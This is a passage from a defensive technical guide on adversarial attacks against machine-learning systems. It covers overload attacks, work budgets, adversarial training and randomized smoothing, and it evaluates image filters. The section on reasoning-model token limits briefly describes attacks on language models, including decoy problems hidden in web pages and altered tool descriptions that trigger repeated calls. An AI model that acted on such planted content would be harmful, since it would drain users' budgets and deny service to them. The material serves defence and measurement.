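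The cap keeps the system on time under attack, but its answers can still be wrong. If it keeps the highest-scoring boxes, high-scoring phantom boxes can displace real objects. There is also little evidence for such caps so far. The survey's best measurement comes from TrackShield, a defence inside an object tracker, whose caps alone cut the attacked stage's running time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues found no comparable measurement for a cap on the boxes entering suppression. They also warn that an attacker can stay just below the cap at every stage and still overload the whole system, so the system also needs a limit on total work.

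### GateDrain: overloading a shared model

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied budgets for a shared model. They attacked a system in which a small model on a device classifies each image in 1.3 milliseconds. If the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely classes is below 0.72, the device sends the image to a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the device sends about 46% of ordinary images to the cloud. The small model alone is 74.3% accurate and the large one 90.8%. The combination reaches 89.8% with less than half the cloud work of sending every image.

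The attack changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, in whichever direction narrows the gap. It raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Even changes of 0.5/255 were enough, while random noise of 16/255 reached only 90.9%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model and could observe only whether an image went to the cloud raised the share to 88.5% by trying up to 30 random patterns per image.

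An attacker who can submit any picture does not need to alter one. Almost half of the ordinary images already go to the cloud, so the attacker can collect those and send them. This result is more worrying for a public image service, because defences against altered pixels would have no effect on such an attack.

The attack only about doubles the computation per request, and most of the delay comes from queueing. In the simulated service, 50 requests arrive per second and the cloud model can handle 36.5. Normally 46% of requests, about 23 a second, reach the cloud model. If attackers send half of the requests and all of theirs reach it, it receives 25 × 0.46 + 25 = 36.5 a second, which equals its capacity, and the queue grows. For legitimate requests that the cloud accepted, the 99th-percentile delay rose from 166 milliseconds before the attack to 1,737 during it. The increase depends heavily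 on how busy the service already is. At 30 requests a second, the same attack raised the delay by a factor of only 1.6. Gu and colleagues measured the running times of both models on real hardware, but the simulated queue had a single server and no network delay.

They then tried twelve input filters: three strengths each of JPEG compression, coarser colour values and random noise, plus a median filter, random resizing, and a combination of coarser colours with the median filter. Strong JPEG compression worked best against an attacker who did not know about the filter, reducing the share sent to the cloud to 85.6%. When the attacker included the filter in the attack calculation, the share rose back to at least 99.8% for all twelve filters.

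The stronger filters also did harm when nobody was attacking. They lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and made it less confident, which raised the share of ordinary images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points. With that extra load, attackers would need only about 42% of the traffic, instead of 50%, to fill the cloud's capacity.

#### Budgets per user and for everyone

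Gu and colleagues propose a defence that limits how many images each user can send to the cloud, without altering the images. Each user can hold up to five credits and regains them at 0.69 a second. Sending an image to the cloud uses one credit, so a user can send at most 5 + 0.69 × 60, or about 46, images in a minute. If the system refuses an image, the user gets the small model's answer, which is already available.

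An attacker can get round a per-identity allowance by opening more accounts. In the test, 25 attackers split their traffic among 250 identities, each of which stayed well within its allowance. Together, those identities could have sent more than 11,000 images a minute, but the cloud can process only about 2,200. To protect signed-in users, the system bars anonymous users from half of its 64 places and serves signed-in users first. A global budget also limits all anonymous users together to 14.95 images a second, plus an initial burst of 20.

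| Policy during the attack | 99th percentile, signed-in users | 99th percentile, all legitimate users | Legitimate anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Budget per user | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for signed-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Budget per user, reserved places and priority | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| The same with a global budget | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

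The delays cover only requests that the cloud accepted. Priority alone protects signed-in users from long delays, but everyone else waits several times longer than with no defence. The global budget shortens the delay for all legitimate users, but it blocks more than half of the requests that honest anonymous users want to send to the cloud.

That figure follows from the request rates. The attackers send 25 images a second to the cloud, and the 13 honest anonymous users send about 6. The budget admits about 15 of these 31, or 48%, and because it does not distinguish between the two groups, it refuses 52% of the requests from each. A budget of 32 a second refuses only 3% of the honest requests, but it exceeds the combined rate, so the 99th-percentile latency for all legitimate users returns to about 1,550 milliseconds. No budget setting avoids this trade-off while the attackers stay anonymous.

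Gu and colleagues estimate that the refusals also lower the share of correct answers for all legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. The loss is mild because every refused user still gets an answer from the small model. In a service without a small model, refused users would get no answer under the same budget.

A global budget without the other measures gave nearly the same results for users overall: 94 milliseconds and 52% refused, so an operator with little time should install it first. Adding the other measures is worthwhile if many users can sign in, because signed-in users keep their fast service even when the operator relaxes the global budget. If most of the traffic is anonymous, neither option is satisfactory, and the operator may have to buy more capacity or require accounts that are hard to create in bulk.

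### Filters, detectors and queues in a traffic camera

Many systems chain several models together, so one input can create work for all of them. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, built a traffic-monitoring pipeline in which an object detector sends each person it finds to a face recogniser, which needs about 10 billion operations, and each car to a number-plate reader, which needs about 332 billion. Their attack first finds the route that needs the most computation, then alters the image so that the detector reports many objects that take that route, in this case cars.

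The effect on a set of ten images was severe:

| Set-up | Images per second | Number plates processed | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Stricter confidence threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Bounded queues and batching | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| All three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

Without a defence, ten images kept the system busy for half an hour. A stricter confidence threshold removed less than half of the phantom cars, because the attack produces high-confidence detections. Running the plate reader on batches of 16 cars reduced the work per reading but not the number of readings.

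Bounded queues limit the plate reader's work by discarding new items when 100 are already waiting. They restored between half and two thirds of normal throughput, but discarded about 96% of all detections. Li and colleagues infer that a camera under attack would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles. The experiment does not quite support that figure, because nearly all the discarded detections were phantoms and nobody counted the real cars among them. The queue could still discard real cars, since it does not distinguish them from phantoms. A separate limit for each image would at least prevent phantoms in one image from crowding out cars in the next. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a work limit for each route through the pipeline.

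The test of filters used sets of 100 images. Throughput was 0.66 images a second without an attack. With one attacked image in the set, it fell to 0.32 without a defence, 0.58 with faint random noise and 0.52 with smoothing. With ten, it fell to 0.04 without a defence, and noise and smoothing raised it only to 0.16 and 0.18. Li and colleagues describe no attack adapted to these filters, and the GateDrain results suggest that such an attack would do much better. A filter that needs little computation is still useful against attackers who download a ready-made method, but a large generative filter is harder to justify in a system already short of time.

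Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect attacks, using 900 clean and 90 attacked images. In five runs with one attacked image in 100, it caught the attack three times, and throughput was normal. It missed the attack twice, and throughput fell by half. When all ten images were attacks, their table shows that the classifier caught eight. The two it missed caused 1,895 plate readings and kept the system busy for almost nine minutes, so throughput was only 0.019 images a second. Li and colleagues attribute this low throughput to the lack of clean images, without which they say no classifier can separate clean from attacked images. But a classifier that judges each image by itself does not depend on the mixture.

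This makes detection a much weaker defence for availability than its success rate suggests. It can reduce the work that a budget has to limit, but it cannot replace the budget. In these tests, a normal image led to 0.64 plate readings on average, and an attacked one led to more than 900. If 1% of images are attacks and the owner can tolerate 10% more work than usual, the detector may miss at most about 0.7% of the attacks. The detector also has to avoid false alarms, which an attacker can provoke to deny service to others.

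### Adversarial training and ensembles

Adversarial training teaches the detector not to report phantom objects in the first place. Wang and colleagues noticed that an attacker can create phantoms more easily in the background, such as sky or road, than on top of real objects. During training, they therefore altered mainly the background, to raise the detector's estimate that an object is present. The detector learns to ignore these changes, and its detection of real objects suffers less than if the whole image were altered.

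On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, an attacked detector processed 13 frames a second before this training and 43 after it, which is enough for video at 30 frames a second. The training also reduced accuracy on unattacked images, by an amount that depended strongly on the type of image. YOLOv5's accuracy score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on a standard set of everyday photographs, but from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving scenes. A vehicle would have this lower accuracy all the time, even though nobody has altered the vast majority of its frames.

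A cap on candidate boxes reduces accuracy in ordinary traffic much less than adversarial training does, but it cannot help the detector find the real objects during an attack. On the driving scenes, the detector's accuracy score under the strongest attack was 4.7 without adversarial training and 26.5 with it. The training therefore also protects integrity to some extent, and an owner who needs both properties may accept the lower accuracy in ordinary traffic. For availability alone, the cap is the better choice because training makes phantoms rarer but doesn't limit their number. Wang and colleagues trained with changes of at most 1/255, so a stronger change may still produce too many phantoms.

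Defences for text have had mixed results. Some language classifiers save time by stopping at an early layer once their confidence is high enough, and attackers can keep that confidence low. The survey cites one study in which adversarial training failed to prevent these attacks and cleaning up the text worked better. In another, training on texts with swapped words and synonyms restored nearly normal speed but lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points.

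Ensembles usually make the problem worse because every member adds to the load. The cloud server in the GateDrain study can process 36.5 images a second with one model, but would process about 12 with three of the same size. Its normal load is 23 images a second, so the ensemble would overload it even without an attack. Running each model on separate hardware avoids this overload, but if the system waits for every vote, each extra member gives an attacker another way to delay the answer.

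A system that decides as soon as enough members agree is less exposed, because one slow member does not hold up the rest. The survey mentions SQUAD, which stops early in this way and reduced latency by up to 70.6%, but finds no evidence of how it performs against an attacker who tries to prevent agreement. Extra models are more useful for availability when they share the incoming requests or stand by as replacements, like the small backup model in the previous section, which takes over when the main one stalls.

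### Token limits for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps varies greatly between questions. ReasoningBomb's prompts produced replies averaging about 18,800 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions did. Limiting requests does little to prevent this, because ten requests a minute produce 5,000 tokens if each reply is 500 tokens long, but 188,000 if each is 18,800. Li and colleagues' ThinkTrap prompts exploited this gap in request limits, so a provider should count tokens as well as requests.

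Many methods for shortening a model's reasoning make it write less in general but don't set a maximum. A provider can instruct the model to be concise, which in one study cut replies by about 48%, or adjust its weights so that it tends to write less. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the weights, shortened the reasoning for a set of school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Both approaches save money on ordinary questions, but an attacker can write a prompt that overrides the instruction, and a model that tends to write less can still produce a long reply. As Gu and colleagues point out in the survey, only software outside the model that stops the reply after a set number of tokens guarantees a maximum.

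Such a limit can also cut off legitimate work, because a difficult proof or a long program may need as many tokens as an attack. The user then gets no answer, even though the provider has already paid for most of the computation. The survey argues that fixed limits most hurt people with hard, legitimate questions, but it does not report how often this happens. A provider can estimate this by checking its own records for the share of useful past replies that exceeded the proposed limit and what those users had asked for. The average length is a poor guide, because the few very long replies may be the ones that customers value most.

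A provider could use a gentler rule based on the credits in the GateDrain study. For example, each account could hold up to 40,000 tokens and regain 1,000 a minute. A user could then occasionally ask a question that needs 30,000 tokens, but an attacker with one account could not sustain more than 1,000 a minute. The attacker could still open many accounts, so the provider would also need a global budget, which would affect honest users as before. None of these studies tested this rule on a reasoning model.

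With a budget per user, an innocent user can also lose tokens to an attack. In OverThink, another attack in the survey, the attacker hides decoy problems in public web pages. When a user's question leads a model to such a page, the model still answers correctly but uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, all counted against that user's budget. For models that read outside material, a provider would do better to set a separate limit on the reasoning each document may cause, though this requires software that can trace reasoning to the document that caused it.

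Limits on single replies also fail when the model can use tools. An attack called Beyond Max Tokens alters a tool's description so that the model calls the tool repeatedly. No single reply has to be unusually long, but the whole task can exceed 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as normal. The budget therefore has to cover the entire task, including every call to a tool or another model.

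### What to measure

GateDrain shows two gaps in the two-second target that the previous section set for the image service. The test for that target sends the slow inputs from a single account, but a per-user budget can pass with one account and fail with 250, so the testers should use many accounts. They should also count refused requests as failures, or at least report them separately. Otherwise a supplier can meet the target by turning away half of the customers.

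For a system with deadlines, the most useful measure is the share of answers that arrive late, with and without the attack. The survey recommends subtracting one share from the other instead of dividing, because a well-built system misses almost no deadlines without an attack, so a ratio would be huge or undefined. If misses rise from 0.1% to 2%, the difference of 1.9 percentage points is more informative than a factor of 20. Vehicle engineers also need to know the longest run of consecutive misses, since ten late frames in a row are more dangerous than ten spread over an hour. In systems with queues, testers should keep measuring after the attack stops to see how long the backlog takes to clear.

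Tests of a shared service should measure the delay to legitimate users, because an attacker's requests can be slow without delaying anyone else, or fast while others wait. Testers should report the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of this delay at several levels of ordinary traffic, since the same attack was almost harmless at 30 requests a second and crippling at 50.

Finally, testers should count the useful work that the system completes, which for the traffic camera means real number plates read per minute. Images per second and queue length don't show this. Testers should also record the computing bill. In a smart-home pipeline that Li and colleagues tested for *AESOP*, the attack increased computation 870-fold but only doubled the delay, because a large language model already took most of the time. An operator who watched only response times would not have noticed the attack until the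 bill arrived.

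## Protecting integrity: adversarial training and certified robustness

A system can meet every deadline and still give the answer an attacker wants. Work budgets don't prevent this, so an owner who ranks integrity first has to defend the model itself. Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often. Certificates rule out every attack up to a stated size on a given input, but they require much more computation for each answer.

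### The training loop

The simplest adversarial training attacks each image with a single gradient step. Most current versions take several. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights θ fixed, find the change δ that raises the loss J the most while moving no input value by more than ε. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find the weights for which this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data, is lowest. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training algorithm approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, it goes through these steps:

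1. It adds a small random change to each image.
2. It computes how the loss changes with each input value, and moves every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from the original. This is the projection. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat, often ten times.
4. It computes the loss on the attacked images with their true labels and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next batch faces an attack on the new weights.

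Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained against a ten-step attack with a step size of 2/255 and a total perturbation limit of 8/255. They put the computation for each training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one. One-step training needs less computation, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack and abruptly loses its resistance to stronger ones. Engineers who use one-step training should therefore keep testing the network with a multi-step attack during training.

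Many recipes also use a loss called TRADES to balance performance on clean and attacked images. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty, weighted by a factor β, for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. A larger β should increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that robustness improved only up to a point. When they raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and dropped to 70.69% with β at 6.

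### An example with two inputs

A simple example is a model that multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by −1, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the model outputs "yes", which is correct.

The attacker lowers the score by reducing the first value and raising the second. A change of 0.1 to each gives (0.2, 0.3) and a score of 0.1, so the answer stays the same. A change of 0.2 gives (0.1, 0.4) and a score of −0.2, which flips the answer. The score falls by three times the change, because the weights have sizes 2 and 1, so the answer flips once the change exceeds 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so one step is enough to find the worst change. In a neural network the gradient changes with the input, so the attack has to keep recalculating it.

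Now suppose the model trains on the input after the change of 0.2. With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 1, each update multiplies the attacked input by the factor 1/(1 + e^score) and adds the result to the weights. At a score of −0.2 this factor is 0.55, so the first update moves the weights from (2, −1) to (2.05, −0.78). After three updates the weights are (2.16, −0.37) and the attacked input scores 0.07, so the model classifies it correctly.

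The model achieved this mostly by relying less on the second feature, which makes it wrong on some inputs that nobody has attacked. For example, the correct answer for another input, (0.1, 0.5), is "no". The old weights gave it −0.3, which is right, but the new ones give it 0.03, which is wrong. Real training data contains both kinds of example, and they push the weights in opposite directions, so training ends in a compromise. Clean accuracy falls because features that an attacker can easily change may also carry useful information.

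### Current accuracy and what it costs

Researchers mostly compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a suite of four attacks called AutoAttack. Three use the model's gradients and the fourth uses only its outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave more accurate results than the original publications for almost every defence in a large study. In late 2020, the leaderboard listed four published defences with a robust accuracy below 2%.

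The table shows how far the figures have moved since then. The figure for the ImageNet leader comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. A larger model that is missing from that comparison does better. Wang, Li and colleagues trained it on more than a billion captioned web images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024).

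| Model | Limit per value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, early PGD training (2018) | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leader in late 2020 | 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues (2025) | 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
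| ImageNet, leader according to Bunzel (2026) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues (2024) | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

A higher CIFAR-10 figure, 75.28%, is still cited, including by Bunzel. It comes from adding MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, to the 2024 model in the table. This seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but an adaptive attack, designed around MeanSparse, then cut the figure to 73.10%, which is lower than without the add-on. RobustBench now records the lower figure. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be too high as well. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has also tried an adaptive attack.

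Much of the recent progress comes from more training data. Wu and colleagues trained a network on only the real CIFAR-10 images and reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. These figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77% when an image generator supplied 90% of the training images. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so part of the apparent conflict between them came from a shortage of examples.

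The extra data also accounts for most of the added computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million images. Ordinary training commonly makes 200 passes through the 50,000 real images, which is 10 million in total. Training on 50 times as many images, with nine times the computation for each, takes 450 times the computation, before counting the larger network. The estimate by Raff and colleagues of 100 to more than 1,000 times is therefore realistic for the leading models.

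Wu and colleagues used a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. At the speed they report, their best model took about 43 hours to train. A smaller model reached 71.31%, 3.7 points lower, in under three hours, about one-sixteenth of the time. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saved computation by training first on shrunken images with weak attacks, then only briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks. Their largest run still used 12 times the computation of the previous best model, and they estimate that it would have needed about 20 times more without these shortcuts.

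#### How much clean accuracy an owner gives up

How much accuracy an owner loses by choosing a robust model depends on what they would otherwise deploy. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design. The first comparison is relevant to an owner whose hardware dictates the network design, and the second to one who can choose any model. The corresponding losses are 7.9 points (counting only exact matches) and 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, and 14.0 and 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, a separate set of pictures with 100 classes. Results on CIFAR-10's ten easy classes are therefore a poor guide to harder tasks.

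The newest models lose less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model by Wu and colleagues is 3.7 points below the best ordinary one, which reaches 99.5%. In the cost model from the section on priorities, this gives a break-even attack rate of about 4.8% of inputs if all errors cost the same, or 5 inputs in 10,000 if an attacker's success costs 100 times as much. The 4.8% rate improves on the 9.5% calculated there from typical models, but an owner can get it only by paying for training on this scale or by finding an existing model of this kind for the task.

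### Limits to scaling

To estimate how far more computation could raise robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues also trained eight sizes of network on generated data sets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, data set size and data quality. The formulas predict a ceiling of about 90% on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so gaining the remaining 16 points would require around a billion times as much computation, unless someone finds a better method.

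The ceiling may exist because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. The researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and the humans' accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. Some images no longer showed anything recognisable, and others clearly showed a different animal. The team judged that the original label no longer fitted 727 of them. If people classified every test image outside these 2,629 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

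The human estimate comes from only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Still, the agreement between two such different estimates makes the ceiling credible. A contract that requires 95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 therefore sets a target that people cannot meet either. Removing the invalid images raises the best model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points attributable to the model.

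The same formulas can also help an owner with limited computation decide how to divide it between training a network and running it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data, beat an earlier record holder with 267 million and needed less than a third of the computation per image. The owner can therefore use more computation once, in training, and less on every image afterwards.

### Changes outside the training limit

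Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training, and much less against others. In the example with two inputs, training against a change of 0.2 moved the flipping point from 0.133 to about 0.227, just past the size used in training. A buyer should therefore ask for robust accuracy at several attack sizes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) similarly considers a range of sizes, scoring each defence by how close its whole curve of accuracy against attack size comes to the best curve that any defence achieves.

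The kind of change matters even more. Researchers measure the size of a change in three main ways. The limit used so far, written ℓ∞, caps the largest change to any one value. The ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ₁ distance is the sum of the changes regardless of sign. With values from 0 to 1, an ℓ₁ limit of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black RGB pixels white, which an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 forbids.

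Wang and colleagues tested ImageNet models that had met only ℓ∞ attacks in training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for four of them:

| Network | ℓ∞ limit 4/255 (trained on) | ℓ₂ limit 2 (new) | ℓ₁ limit 75 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, enlarged images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g, trained on web images | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

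The weakest model lost 70% of its robust accuracy when the attacker switched to a few large changes, and the strongest lost a third. More data and a larger network clearly helped with kinds of change that were not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that replacing the network's first layers, called the stem, also improved robustness to these unseen kinds of change, even more than to the kind used in training.

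These tests allow much smaller changes than an attacker can make to a physical object. A white sticker on a black background that covers 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of a 224 by 224 image, has an ℓ₁ size of 7,500, a hundred times the limit in the test. The results in the table can't be used to predict how the models would perform against such a sticker, and there are separate certified defences for patch attacks.

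An owner can train a model on several kinds of change at once, but has to know them beforehand, and each one adds computation. Testing the model first takes less computation. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, attacks the same model under all three distance measures, because a model can score well under one and fail under another.

### Certificates through randomized smoothing

Unlike testing, a certificate can rule out every attack within a given limit, whatever method the attacker uses. The calculation above is a certificate for the model with two inputs, because it shows that changing each value by less than 0.133 cannot flip the answer. Such an exact calculation is usually impractical for a large neural network, so randomized smoothing certifies a modified version of the model instead.

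The system makes many copies of the input and adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. The network classifies the copies, and the system returns the class with the most votes. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the noisy copies shift with it, but their new distribution still largely overlaps the old one. The network gives the same answers in the overlap as before, which limits how much the vote shares can change. This limit depends on the size of the shift relative to σ, not on the network's internals.

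Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the ℓ₂ size of the attack is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. With σ at 0.25, p_A at 0.9 and p_B at 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

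More noise does not always give a larger radius. If doubling σ to 0.5 makes the image so hard to recognise that the vote narrows to 0.75 against 0.25, R is 0.34, almost the same as before, and the model will misclassify more ordinary images. Engineers therefore train the network on noisy images and choose σ for the size of attack the model must withstand.

#### What the radius covers

A radius of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 is smaller than it sounds, because the ℓ₂ distance adds up changes over the whole image. An attacker who changes a single colour value can move it by 82 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each can move by only about 1.5/255, compared with 8/255 in the standard test. On a 224 by 224 image, even a radius of 0.5 allows a one-step change to only 11% of the values.

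In published results, certified defences protect against smaller attacks than adversarial training does at similar accuracy. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using a generative model to remove the noise from the noisy copies of each image before an ordinary classifier labelled them. The adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues has nearly the same accuracy, 70.4%, under attacks four times as large. A better attack of the same size could lower that figure, but no attack within the certified radius can lower certified accuracy.

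#### The cost of each answer

The system can only estimate p_A from the votes, so it uses a lower bound. If all n copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), and p_B is at most 1 minus that bound. The next table applies this to σ = 0.25. Its last column assumes a server that can classify 36.5 images a second, like the cloud model in the GateDrain study.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound for p_A | Certified radius | Time per input |
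|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 27 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 46 minutes |

These are the most favourable cases, since real votes are rarely unanimous. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical for this reason. An owner can reduce the computation by certifying a test set once, offline, and using perhaps 100 copies for each live input. The test then shows what share of inputs the smoothed model can protect, but a live answer has a guarantee only if the system computes one for it. When the vote is too close, the system has to abstain, so it needs a fallback.

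Running 100 classifications per picture also makes a latency attack easier, because an attacker needs only a hundredth as many requests to fill the service's capacity. This alone rules out smoothing on every upload for the image service, whose owner ranks availability first.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. RobustBench counts every misclassification, so its scores measure robustness to untargeted attacks. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another lowers a model's robust accuracy on ImageNet as much as mistaking a terrier for a bus.

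Most real attackers care which wrong answer they get. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture wants it to pass as harmless, and gains nothing if the service confuses one forbidden category with another. The requirement should therefore limit the share of altered forbidden pictures that the service accepts. Untargeted robust accuracy gives a safe upper bound on this share. If that accuracy is 75%, at most 25% of test images can end up in any chosen wrong class. The true share may be much lower, so an owner who relies on the bound could demand more robustness than the deployment needs.

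A targeted test takes more work because a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible targets for each image. Testers can cover only the harmful ones, which the owner has to list. They should attack each listed target directly, because an untargeted attack stops at the nearest wrong answer and may miss a more harmful one within reach. A malware scanner has only one wrong answer for a malicious file, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same.

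Certificates can reflect the difference too. To rule out one target, the owner replaces p_B in the formula with that target's probability. Suppose a noisy stop sign gets the label "stop" with probability 0.9, "give way" with 0.099 and "speed limit" with 0.001. The radius against any change of label is still about 0.32, but the radius against "speed limit" is 0.55. If a car would stop or slow down for both "stop" and "give way", the larger radius is the relevant one.

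### Choosing a method for integrity

Adversarial training is the right choice when attackers can probe or copy the model, when they must keep their changes within limits that the training can imitate, and when the owner can accept the loss of clean accuracy. A service that screens pictures for forbidden content may meet all three conditions, since the uploader usually wants the picture to stay recognisable. Because the method adds no delay, it suits strict response times better than any defence that runs with each input.

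The scanner is harder to protect because malware authors can append as much data as they like, which makes a limit on the change per byte meaningless. Engineers can instead train the scanner on files altered with the tools that attackers use. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Lucas and colleagues that examines this approach for malware. But the training must add very few false alarms, so the scanner's owner should measure those first.

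Several signs show that adversarial training was the wrong choice, or that somebody did it badly:

- Robust accuracy is high at the size used in training and collapses slightly above it or under another distance measure.
- Attacks that see only the model's outputs succeed more often than attacks that use its weights. The second group has more information and should do better, so the gradients are probably misleading the test. *Auto-ART* checks for such discrepancies before it starts the main evaluation.
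- Incident reports describe stickers, cropped pictures or poisoned data, while the supplier's tests all concern small pixel changes.
- Complaints about ordinary errors increase after the switch, especially for one class or group of customers. Zhao and colleagues list such unfairness among the method's four main problems.

Randomized smoothing suits small numbers of important, non-urgent decisions where small digital changes to the input are a realistic threat and someone needs a guarantee that they will not alter the result. An archive that checks a few hundred scanned documents overnight, for example, could spend half a minute on each. The method is too slow for a vehicle camera that has 33 milliseconds per frame, and alterations to road signs would not be confined to an ℓ₂ limit.

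The clearest sign of a bad fit is a certified radius smaller than the changes found in actual attacks. An owner can check this by measuring the ℓ₂ distance between known altered inputs and their originals. If most of those distances are 5 and the certificates end at 0.5, the guarantee is correct but does not cover most of the attacks. Another warning sign is a model that often abstains on ordinary inputs. A third is a supplier who quotes certified accuracy for a test set but runs the model without the noisy copies, because the guarantee applies only to the vote over those copies, not to a single pass through the network.

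## Protecting integrity: input filters and detectors against an attacker who adapts

Adversarial training needs access to a model's weights, and randomized smoothing needs many passes through the network for each answer. An owner who has bought a finished model, or who lacks the resources for either method, can still put a filter or a detector in front of it. Filters and detectors often do very well in published tests, but many of those tests use attacks designed for an unprotected model, and the results have rarely held up against an attacker who knows about the defence.

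### How filters and detectors should work

A targeted attack depends on a precise pattern of small changes, which a filter should disrupt while leaving the picture recognisable. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and smoothing averages neighbouring pixels so that increases and decreases cancel out. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to hide the attacker's pattern. A generative model trained to remove noise from pictures then removes it in many small steps, which should produce an ordinary picture.

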